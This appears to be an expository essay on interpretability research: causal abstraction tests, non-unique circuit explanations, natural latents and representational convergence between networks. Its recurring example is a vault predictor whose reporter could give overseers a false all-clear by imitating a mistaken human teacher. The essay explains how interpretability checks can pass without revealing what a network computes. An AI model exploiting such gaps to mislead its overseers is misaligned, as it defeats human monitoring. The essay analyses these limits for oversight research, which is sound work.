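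Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. A computer running WordStar would have displayed a different letter if someone had pressed a different key. To implement a program, an object must also match the program's *counterfactuals*, meaning what the program would have done in circumstances that did not arise. Putnam's mapping does not specify what the rock would have done next if its second condition had been different.

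But Chalmers also found that counterfactuals are not enough. Suppose a system gives the right outputs and stores all its inputs. An automaton's state depends only on its starting state and the inputs it has received, so a mapping can read that state from the stored inputs and be correct for every possible input. If the system also has a dial to represent the starting state, it implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. Chalmers therefore added the requirement that the program's state have several components, each corresponding to a separate part of the system.

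### Swapping one variable

Interpretability researchers adapted *causal abstraction* from the theory of causation to test counterfactuals in neural networks. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm, makes matching changes to the algorithm and the network, and checks whether the outputs still agree.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used a task about four objects. The answer is "yes" if the first two are the same and the last two are also the same, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise it is "no". One algorithm for this task has a single intermediate variable:

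1. Set $v$ to "same" or "different" for the first pair.
2. Output "yes" if $v$ is also the right word for the second pair.

In one input, the *base*, the items in the first pair are the same and those in the second are different. In another, the *source*, the reverse is true. The algorithm outputs "no" for both. If it runs on the base with $v$ replaced by its value from the source, $v$ is now "different", the items in the second pair are still different, and the output becomes "yes".

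To make the same change in a network, a researcher has to know where the network keeps $v$. Imagine a network with a layer of two numbers. Let $L$ be 1 if the first pair is the same and 0 if not, let $R$ do the same for the second pair, and suppose that the layer holds

$$h = (L + R,\; L - R).$$

The later layers output "yes" whenever the second number is zero. Neither neuron holds $L$ on its own, but an *alignment map*, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, can recover it:

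$$\phi(h) = \left(\tfrac{h_1 + h_2}{2},\; \tfrac{h_1 - h_2}{2}\right) = (L, R).$$

The swap then takes four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs. The layer holds $(1, 1)$ for the base and $(1, -1)$ for the source.
2. Apply the map, which gives $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$.
3. Replace the first number of the base's pair with the source's, which gives $(0, 0)$.
4. Reverse the map, which again gives $(0, 0)$, and run the later layers. The second number is zero, so the network outputs "yes", as the algorithm did.

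*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This map scores 100%. Swapping either neuron alone would have given a score of 50%, no better than guessing.

With a real network, nobody knows the map in advance, so researchers decide how many of the translated numbers should hold $v$ and then train the map to make the outputs agree, keeping the network's weights fixed. The map has to be reversible so that it neither adds nor loses information about the layer. Most researchers also require it to be linear because they expect networks to encode features linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

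### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction on the map, the test becomes trivial. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
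- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a number of its own, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

When these conditions hold, for *any* algorithm that solves the task, some reversible map gives perfect agreement on every swap. The swaps can use any value that arises from a real input or an earlier swap.

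The proof relies on the freedom to choose which activation vector a swapped state maps back to. Suppose there are four inputs and a layer of two numbers, and the map sends the four activation vectors to $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$, $(3, 3)$ and $(4, 4)$. Either number then identifies the input, so it determines the value of any variable in any algorithm. Replacing the first number of the fourth input with that of the second gives $(2, 4)$. No input produces this pair, so the inverse map can send it to any activation vector not already in use. If the algorithm outputs "yes" for this swap, we can choose a vector that makes the network output "yes". There are infinitely many such vectors, so every swap can have its own.

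A map like this is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to retain the input and be able to produce each output, since the map does the rest of the computation.

The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all the information about its input, if one ignores rounding. Some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, which would violate the third condition, but this seems rare in practice.

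The theorem closely resembles Chalmers's second result, though Sutter and colleagues don't cite the older debate about rocks and walls. In both cases, a system that retains its input and gives the right output can pass for an implementation of anything with the same behaviour. Causal abstraction includes Chalmers's two remedies, since it tests counterfactuals and gives each variable its own place. Neither helps if the map is unrestricted, because the map determines which parts of the layer count as separate and what state the network would have been in after a swap.

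### From trained networks to random ones

Proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing power. For the four-object task, they used a small network with three layers of 16 neurons. Maps that could only pick out neurons generally did worst. Linear maps did well in the early layers, but their accuracy fell substantially in the third. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network computes early on whether the pairs match and has discarded the information by the third layer. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most powerful map scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

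No map got much above 50% with one algorithm, which copies the first object into its intermediate variable and then computes the answer in a single step. Further tests suggested that the network held the information but the map was too small to use it, so in practice researchers can fail to find the theorem's map.

The other experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names are repeated in the same order or in reverse. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, including two that never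 learned the task, and the alignment reached 100% at every size when the models had random weights.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random network can score 100% on swaps because the map's training supplies the right answers. Without a swap, applying the map and then reversing it leaves the activations unchanged, so the network still performs badly on the task. An overseer could therefore screen out random networks by checking their ordinary answers first. This wouldn't help with a network that solves the task by some other algorithm, the case the theorem covers.

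How powerful the map had to be depended on how far training had progressed. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from random initialization onwards, and a four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip around step 1,000. Maps of one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close to perfect only in the finished model. The linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

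### Why this is a dilemma

The theorem doesn't refute causal abstraction, because it doesn't rule out tests with linear maps. A linear map can't serve as a lookup table for arbitrary swaps, so a network can fail a linear test, which makes a pass informative. But the causal tests can't themselves justify using linear maps. Researchers therefore have to assume how a network encodes information before they can learn anything from a causal test, even though they hoped such tests would reveal the encoding.

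Restricting the test to linear maps can also make it miss representations that a network uses. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks encode information non-linearly, including recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. If the vault's predictor represented tampering in a way that no linear map could isolate, a linear test would fail even though the later layers relied on that representation. A test with a powerful enough non-linear map would succeed, but it would also succeed for a predictor that didn't represent tampering at all. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They lean towards the linear hypothesis because the scores of linear maps followed the language model's performance so closely, but they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did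 on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the answer itself.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Several descriptions can also pass causal tests for reasons other than flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test each one. They call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard.

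Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first" and accept either. An explanation has to specify which gates the network uses and which neurons implement them.

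One way to explain a network is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They could label each circuit's neurons as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways that were consistent with the activations.

A single neuron can fit more than one description. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when either one is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Some such labels fail when we try to fit them to the next layer, but evidently many survive.

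The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match it when activations are swapped between inputs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Together the two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. These mappings only sort the activations of chosen neurons into 0 and 1. They use no learned non-linear map that could supply the answers, so banning powerful maps would not remove the problem.

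The number grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Result of the search | Hidden layers of 2 neurons | Hidden layers of 5 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of circuit interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of perfect mappings from an algorithm | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are too low because the search left out the larger circuits. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may differ from such toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to go away at scale should explain why.

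Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as rivals if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But if a network computes a variable in one layer and passes it on to the next, swapping its value at either layer can work perfectly, and both locations are correct. Explanations that attribute different algorithms to the same network are harder to reconcile.

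Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. An overseer who wants to predict a network's output can likewise use any explanation that works. An overseer who wants to monitor or disable a process needs more, because if 85 circuits can each produce the behaviour, someone watching only one may miss the same computation happening elsewhere. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that would help, in which an explanation must also account for the parts it leaves out. A circuit that computes XOR on its own would fail this test if the full network worked just as well without it.

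### A dictionary that makes the teacher right

A similar problem arises for the vault's reporter. A critic of the original proposal described it in logical terms on an online forum. A reporter that translates the predictor's internal states into English needs a dictionary that matches words such as "diamond" with parts of the predictor. Given a dictionary, each English sentence is true or false of the predictor's state. Training searches for a dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true, and such dictionaries are easy to come by.

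Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation of its words. It doesn't show that a particular finite network contains such an interpretation, but the larger the network is relative to the set of answers, the more candidates it contains.

Suppose a photograph fools the teacher into labelling the scene "the diamond is in the vault". This sentence is false under the intended dictionary, which matches "diamond" with the predictor's variable for the actual stone, but true under another dictionary, which matches "diamond" with whatever produces a diamond-shaped patch in the footage. Training favours the second dictionary because it agrees with the teacher. A reporter that used it would always report accurately what its dictionary implied, but would still give the same false all-clear as the human simulator.

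More labelled scenes would eliminate dictionaries that fit by coincidence, such as one that matched "diamond" with the predictor's states for eggs, but not the dictionary that shares the teacher's mistakes. A speaker can object when a human translator misrepresents them, but the reporter gets feedback only from the teacher during training.

Interventions show how the predictor responds when someone changes it, but the theorem of Sutter and colleagues limits how much of the missing feedback they can provide. If the dictionary can be as complicated as the alignment maps in the proof, it can fit the intervention results as easily as it fits the answers. The critic suggested training reporters to imitate interpretability experts, and tracking each of the predictor's representations from the point in training where it first appears. This would at least make the reporter depend on the predictor's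 structure, but the reporter would copy the experts' mistakes, and the experts would still need some way to choose among explanations that all pass their tests.

### Simpler maps and harder tests

The obvious response is to limit how complicated a map can be. Interpretability researchers had the same debate about powerful probes years earlier, and proposed remedies such as checking how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels or reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

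An overseer can still learn from comparing a trained network with a random one. If an eight-layer map scores 100% on both, its score on the trained network is no evidence of what training produced. If a linear map does well only on the trained network, training has made the variable easier to extract. The comparison gives a graded measure rather than a yes-or-no answer, and nobody has to set a limit on the map's complexity in advance.

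A better reason than simplicity to prefer linear maps is that the next layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a linear map finds roughly what that layer could extract in one step. But later layers can combine what earlier ones extract, so a variable that no linear map finds may still affect the output. Simplicity also often fails to single out one description. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account of what a network does.

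Another response is to require the map to work on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on other data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low, as one would expect if the map had memorised its answers.

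This test is more demanding when its inputs differ more from the training examples. The near-perfect scores also came from examples held back from the map's training, so a random split would not have exposed the problem. For the vault, an overseer could train the map on scenes where someone covers the lens and test it on scenes where someone alters the camera's software. A map that had memorised answers, or had found only the network's response to flat objects near the lens, would probably fail.

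New inputs are less help against the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, and their tests covered all of them, so there is no new input that could separate the explanations. To choose between them, a researcher would need a different kind of evidence, such as the effect of removing a part of the network that one explanation treats as essential.

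### Explanations to be discovered

One could also deny that all these descriptions are equally good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network which generalises well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, its *ur-explanation*, in the structure it learned during training. They consider a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation at each layer, as well as giving the same outputs.

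Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known defence of scientific realism, the view that successful theories are at least roughly true. If a theory makes accurate new predictions, it would be a miracle for it to be completely wrong. They apply this reasoning twice. First, networks make accurate predictions about data they weren't trained on, so their internal states probably correspond to real structure in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent what the explanation says, then the explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

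The first step is plausible and counts against the idea that a trained network has no more definite structure than Putnam's rock, but it doesn't establish that only one description of that structure is correct. The second step is strongest when only one explanation succeeds. In the XOR network, two different algorithms achieved perfect scores, so a perfect score can't show which of them the network uses.

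Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that their standard is stricter. An algorithm whose only variable is the order of two names accounts for very little of the information in an activation vector with hundreds of numbers, so it would match the network poorly layer by layer, even if it did well on swaps. A complete record of the network's calculations always matches perfectly, but they set aside this "straightforward explanation" because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A useful explanation therefore has to give up some accuracy for brevity, and researchers again have to decide how much, as they do when they choose how complex a map can be.

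Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants guarantees about a critical system needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to monitor or roughly steer it. This is compatible with a single ur-explanation, because the same thing can have many accurate summaries at different levels of detail. But differences in detail can't reconcile two explanations at the same level that attribute different logic gates to the same neuron.

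## Representations that different learners share

If one small network can have thousands of explanations, studying a single network may never give a reason to prefer one of them. Another approach is to compare learners. If every good learner of an environment would develop a variable for the diamond's location, that is a reason to prefer this variable over a description that fits only one network. An overseer would also be more likely to recognise the variable, because people learn from the same environment.

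The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry that two theories could predict exactly the same things with entirely different internal structures. Good learners, likewise, might have nothing in common beyond their predictions. But *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points to signs that learners do agree. Babies, for instance, pick up a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have worked out most of the things it could refer to. The paper looks for conditions that would guarantee such agreement.

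### Mediation and redundancy

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model does not observe directly but uses to explain its observations. If the observations are the positions and speeds of gas molecules, the temperature can be a latent variable. (The word "latent" has a narrower meaning when applied to sparse autoencoders.)

Suppose the observations come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* over these parts if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* requires the parts to be independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

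$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda].$$

Someone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. *Redundancy* requires each part to be enough, by itself, to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

This is more demanding than the redundancy of physical records, because here every part must carry the information.

Temperature almost meets both conditions. Measuring either region gives nearly the same temperature, and molecular collisions are chaotic enough that the regions' other details are nearly independent.

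A natural latent meets both conditions, so it contains everything the parts share and nothing else. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A complete list of the molecules in the first region satisfies mediation, because it leaves nothing about that region to learn, but nobody could recover the list from the second region. A constant satisfies redundancy, because anyone can state it without looking at either region, but it leaves the two regions correlated.

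### Why the other learner must have it

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same world. Alice and Bob divide the data into the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and assign the same probabilities to them, though they may disagree about other things. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

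The main step shows that any variable $R$ recoverable from each part is a function of any variable $M$ that makes the parts independent. When $R$ has a list of separate possible values, the reasoning is short:

1. Suppose $M$ has the value $m$, and let $p$ be the probability that $R$ then has the value $r$.
2. Calculate $R$ from the first part, and again from the second. Each calculation gives $r$ with probability $p$.
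3. The parts are independent given $m$, so both calculations give $r$ with probability $p \times p$.
4. But the two calculations always agree, so both give $r$ with probability $p$.
5. Therefore $p = p^2$, which is true only if $p$ is 0 or 1. The value of $M$ settles the value of $R$.

Alice's natural latent can be recovered from each part, $X_1$ or $X_2$, and Bob's latent makes the parts independent (mediation), so hers is a function of his. Conversely, if Alice's latent must be a function of any mediating latent Bob might use, it must be recoverable from each part, which is the redundancy condition. This is because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If both learners have natural latents, each can translate the other's without loss.

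The theorem doesn't limit how complicated the translation is. If Bob's latent is a complete list of the molecules in one region, the temperature is a function of it, but Bob may never have calculated the temperature. A network layer that retains its whole input determines every natural latent of that input, even if later layers use none of them. An overseer would still have to find the right function. A powerful enough function can also produce a match by doing the calculation itself, as it can in causal tests.

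Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to represent natural latents explicitly. A system with limited capacity would tend to keep the smallest summary that links one observation to another, and a system that must not depend on any single input would tend to track what many inputs share. They present this as an intuition, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because the share of heads in either batch is a good estimate of the bias. For a coin that is close to fair, the typical error is

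$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016,$$

or about 1.6 percentage points. If the true bias is 60%, one batch might suggest 61% and the other 59%.

Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorem has to tolerate errors of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a variable falls short of redundancy by the bits of uncertainty that remain about it after seeing one part. Their worked example uses a cruder variable than the bias, the median of the first batch, which is effectively whether most of its flips were heads. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this majority. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Most of that uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins, whose majority could go either way.

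The majority is easy to recover, but it isn't a natural latent because it fails mediation. Coins with biases of 60% and 90% will both almost certainly produce a majority of heads. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second probably has about 900 as well, and someone who knew only the majority could not have predicted that. Making a variable cruder therefore helps with redundancy but weakens mediation.

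Smaller batches make the bias harder to recover. The typical error is 5 percentage points with 100 flips and 16 points with 10 flips. With a single flip in each part, there is no useful natural latent, because a variable that one flip determines is either the flip itself, which the other flip doesn't reveal, or a constant, which leaves the flips correlated.

### Facts that no single part reveals

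Suppose a thief replaces the live feed from the vault with a recording that repeats every minute. Any one minute looks normal. Someone could discover the loop only by comparing two minutes and noticing that they match down to the flicker of the lights.

In the simplest case of this kind, the fact of interest is whether two fair, independent coin flips match. Neither flip alone gives any information about this, just as neither of the two neurons revealed tampering until they were compared, so redundancy fails completely. Mediation fails too, because someone who knows that the flips match can infer one from the other.

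Bob can predict these flips as well as anyone without a latent variable. If Alice has a variable for "match", Bob's model may have nothing that corresponds to it, even though the two flips determine its value exactly. Two good learners can therefore make the same predictions about all the data when only one of them represents a fact that matters to an overseer.

Many ordinary concepts cause a milder version of this problem. In an online discussion of the theory, a commenter pointed out that the state of one atom in a dog is equally compatible with a cat or an elephant, so "this is a dog" can't be recovered from a single atom. Larger pieces help, but they might not help with a precisely built machine, where the position of one arm could fit several different activities. A researcher working on the theory agreed that requiring recovery from every part is too strict for everyday concepts. Requiring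 only that the concept survive the loss of any one part is too lax, because people can recognise a dog with far more than one atom missing. An intermediate rule, such as recovery from most random 2% samples, has trouble with elaborate versions of the matching flips. The researchers described this as an active topic.

### Whether the predictor has a diamond

Eliciting a model's knowledge seems to depend on the model sharing some concepts with people. In the vault problem, the predictor may model the world in an arbitrarily alien way, but it is also supposed to know about the diamond and predict better because of it. One online analysis concludes that the diamond must therefore be a *natural abstraction*, a concept that suits the predictor as well as people. Otherwise, there might be no natural difference, from a person's point of view, between the direct translator and the human simulator.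 Specifying the direct translator would then require already having all the predictor's knowledge.

The analysis separates two claims. The first is that the diamond is an especially simple concept for both people and the predictor. The second, which is stronger and could be false, is that the concept is also useful to both for roughly the same reasons. For example, one could follow a footballer's movements with a tracking device or by reading the news. The tracking device works because people move continuously, so where someone was a minute ago limits where they can be now. The news works because it contains facts about tournaments. Both methods locate the same person, but they support different inferences. The predictor might also model individual atoms and never group them into a diamond, even if grouping them would help.

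The theorem on natural latents gives this assumption only partial support. If a camera and a scale under the pedestal each reveal whether the diamond is there, and people and the predictor agree about what both instruments will show, then any latent that the predictor uses to link the two instruments must determine whether the diamond is there. But in the difficult cases, the footage looks the same whether or not someone has stolen the diamond, so the theft can't be recovered from it. The theft might be recoverable from the scale and some other instrument, but people who can't follow the planned actions would disagree with the predictor about what those instruments will show, which violates the theorem's condition that both learners agree.

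A probe can also find the wrong shared concept. The scene's appearance on camera can be recovered from almost any stretch of footage, so it is a good candidate for a natural latent too. Evidence that the predictor shares some concept with people therefore would not show that a probe had found the diamond rather than its appearance.

### Evidence from trained networks

Some early evidence of shared representations came from image classifiers. In 2020, Olah and colleagues reported that several network architectures had developed similar detectors for edges and curves. They suggested that many features might be universal, but described the evidence as anecdotal. Edge detectors are close to the best way to encode small patches of an image, so their recurrence is little evidence of whether networks share a concept such as "dog".

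In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one has learned from pictures and another from text. To test this, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar activation vectors in an image model. They did the same for each caption in a language model, then scored each picture-caption pair by the fraction of the ten neighbours that matched. More capable language models had higher average scores.

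Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that network size can inflate some measures of similarity. With a fixed number of items, longer activation vectors look more similar by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers (768 for models with 24 and 32 layers), so at least one pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

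To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They treated a score that the shuffled data rarely exceeded as zero and rescaled the rest. If that threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.2.$$

After this correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of the vectors mostly lost their upward trend. The correlation between one such measure, linear CKA, and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near one another, but not on the distances between them. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same overall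 arrangement would also have the same neighbours.

### Which things are related, and how far apart

Unlike the others, the measures that still showed agreement after the correction compared only small neighbourhoods and ignored exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two properties with a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. It links all the items within each network using the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links that two networks share. Agreement on these links remained after the correction and generally rose with capability, so the convergence isn't confined to small neighbourhoods.

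You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight if the two networks disagreed about its length. Two lengths that differ by 10% get about 91% of the full weight on the most tolerant setting, and less than 0.01% on a setting a hundred times stricter. Scores are bound to fall under such a rule, but their upward trend with capability also flattened, which is more informative.

The freedom to choose coordinates helps explain why distances agree so poorly, since rescaling a coordinate changes the distances between activation vectors even when the next layer compensates. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds a related effect in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress and reconstruct their input. The final layer can undo an invertible map applied to the compressed input, and the training procedure determines which map the network ends up with. Whether distances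 agree from one run to the next therefore depends on the training procedure, not only on the environment.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be weaker than small collections suggest. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another car because the collection has nothing closer. In a larger collection, an image model might choose a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. The share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that the two kinds of model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour per item to about one for every twelve items. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure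 can detect agreement there.

Some decline is unsurprising, because the ten nearest items are a much smaller share of 15 million than of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% instead, agreement between pictures and text held steady. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions brought the two kinds of model closer, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

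Networks can agree fairly well about the details of a category while disagreeing about the overall layout, so the division between broad and fine is only approximate. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Koepke and colleagues compared how models ranked pairs of pictures by similarity. Within one category, image and language models agreed 77–85% as much as image models agreed with each other. Across the whole set, the figure was only 51–58%.

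Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued in newer language models. It levelled off on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, but partly continued on benchmarks closer to predicting text. They held the image models fixed, so improving both kinds of model together might give a different result.

Average agreement over thousands of pictures can also hide large differences between individual pictures. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how similarly image models represent each picture, and shows that choosing pictures by this measure can raise or lower the agreement between image and language models. High average agreement on ordinary scenes would therefore be weak evidence that two models agree on a rare scene, such as a photograph held in front of a lens.

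An overseer also can't determine from convergence alone what the shared states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, that networks develop similar statistical models, from a stronger one, that they are recovering the structure of reality. They argue that similarity between networks can't establish the stronger reading because similarity, like correlation, faces the disjunction problem. They recommend studying how later parts of a network use the shared states in particular tasks.

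### Who chooses the parts

The theorem about natural latents assumes that both learners divide the data into the same parts, and the choice of parts affects which latents are natural. For example, two containers of gas separated by a movable wall can have the same pressure but different temperatures. Both temperature and pressure can be recovered from each part if the parts are regions within one container, but only the shared pressure can be if the parts are the two containers. Similarly, the coin's bias is a natural latent over two batches of 1,000 flips but not over two single flips.

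This doesn't make natural latents arbitrary, because whoever chooses the parts can't also choose what those parts have in common, and many divisions give nearly the same result. For example, Carol would still find the bias if she put the odd-numbered flips in one batch and the even-numbered ones in the other.

One of the theory's developers has suggested that space and time are a good starting point for choosing the parts, because any physical observer has sensors in particular places and receives information from nearby. This is plausible for the temperature of a gas but less helpful for a language model, whose data arrive as text. The parts could be words, documents or everything that one person wrote, and these divisions may have different natural latents. A word's position in a document also has little to do with where the events it describes took place.

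### Human data and human scales

Different networks may form similar representations because their training data came from the same people. A critical essay on convergence argues that photographs show what people found worth photographing, and that text describes the same things in human categories. On this view, Wikipedia, ImageNet and large web archives are samples of one human culture rather than separate views of the world. Koepke and colleagues also say that the broad agreement they found should be expected, given overlapping internet data.

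This explanation and the Platonic hypothesis both predict that networks trained on human data will agree, so more experiments on such networks can't easily show which is right. Networks trained on measurements that involve less human selection would be a better test, although people still design the instruments and choose what to measure.

If networks develop similar representations because they learn from human data, they may also share people's mistakes. Many networks might develop a variable for popular belief, and their agreement on a common misconception would then add no evidence that it is true. Convergence through human data still makes an overseer more likely to understand a network's concepts, but this benefit could weaken if developers changed how they train networks.

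The critical essay also suggests that shared concepts may be confined to the scales at which people live. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and the transitions between them aren't always smooth. For example, physicists can usually treat short-wavelength light as rays, but near the bright lines where rays bunch together, ray theory predicts infinite brightness. Understanding the actual patterns takes ideas from both ray and wave theory. A network trained only on protein folding or the large-scale structure of the universe might similarly develop concepts with no everyday counterpart.

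The essay presents this as likely but cites no experiment in which capable networks developed concepts that people could not translate. It accepts the mathematics of natural latents, which doesn't depend on scale, but objects to the further assumption that the important variables in any environment will be natural latents that every capable learner finds. The theory's success with gases is limited evidence for that assumption, because a gas in equilibrium is unusually easy to summarise. A few numbers describe what its distant regions share, while a theft planned to leave no trace on camera may have no comparable summary.

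## Representations the system itself can report and use

People can say what they plan to cook for dinner, keep the plan in mind on the way to the shop, and use it to write a list or answer a question. They can do none of this with the signals that keep them upright as they walk. Global workspace theory, an influential account in neuroscience, attributes the difference to a shared channel with limited capacity. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes separately, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters the channel, where the other processes can use it.

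If a network had a similar division, that would be a reason to single out some of its states without comparing it to other networks. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such a division in Anthropic's Claude models. By this criterion, a state is privileged if the system can put it into words, hold it on request and use it in many different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether such a system has experiences, and the argument about privilege doesn't depend on the answer.

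### The Jacobian lens

A language model's vocabulary consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The *Jacobian lens* finds a direction for each token at each layer. Moving an activation vector along that direction tends to make the model output the token, either next or later on. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and choose a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$.
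2. Work out how a tiny change in each number of the activation vector there would change each number in the final layer, at that position and every later one. Mathematicians call this grid of rates a Jacobian.
3. Average the grids over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's original training text:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s \geq t}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_t}.$$

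Here $h_t$ is the activation vector at the chosen layer and position, and $z_s$ is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one.

4. To read an activation vector, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's own last step, which turns final-layer numbers into a score for each token. The top-scoring tokens are the readout.

Averaging over prompts separates a general disposition to output a word from effects specific to one prompt. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers, and that in three prompts the score for "spider" rises with them at rates of $(2, 3)$, $(2, -3)$ and $(2, 0)$. The second number's effect varies with the prompt and averages to zero, so the direction for "spider" is $(2, 0)$. A vector of $(3, 1)$ then scores $2 \times 3 + 0 \times 1 = 6$.

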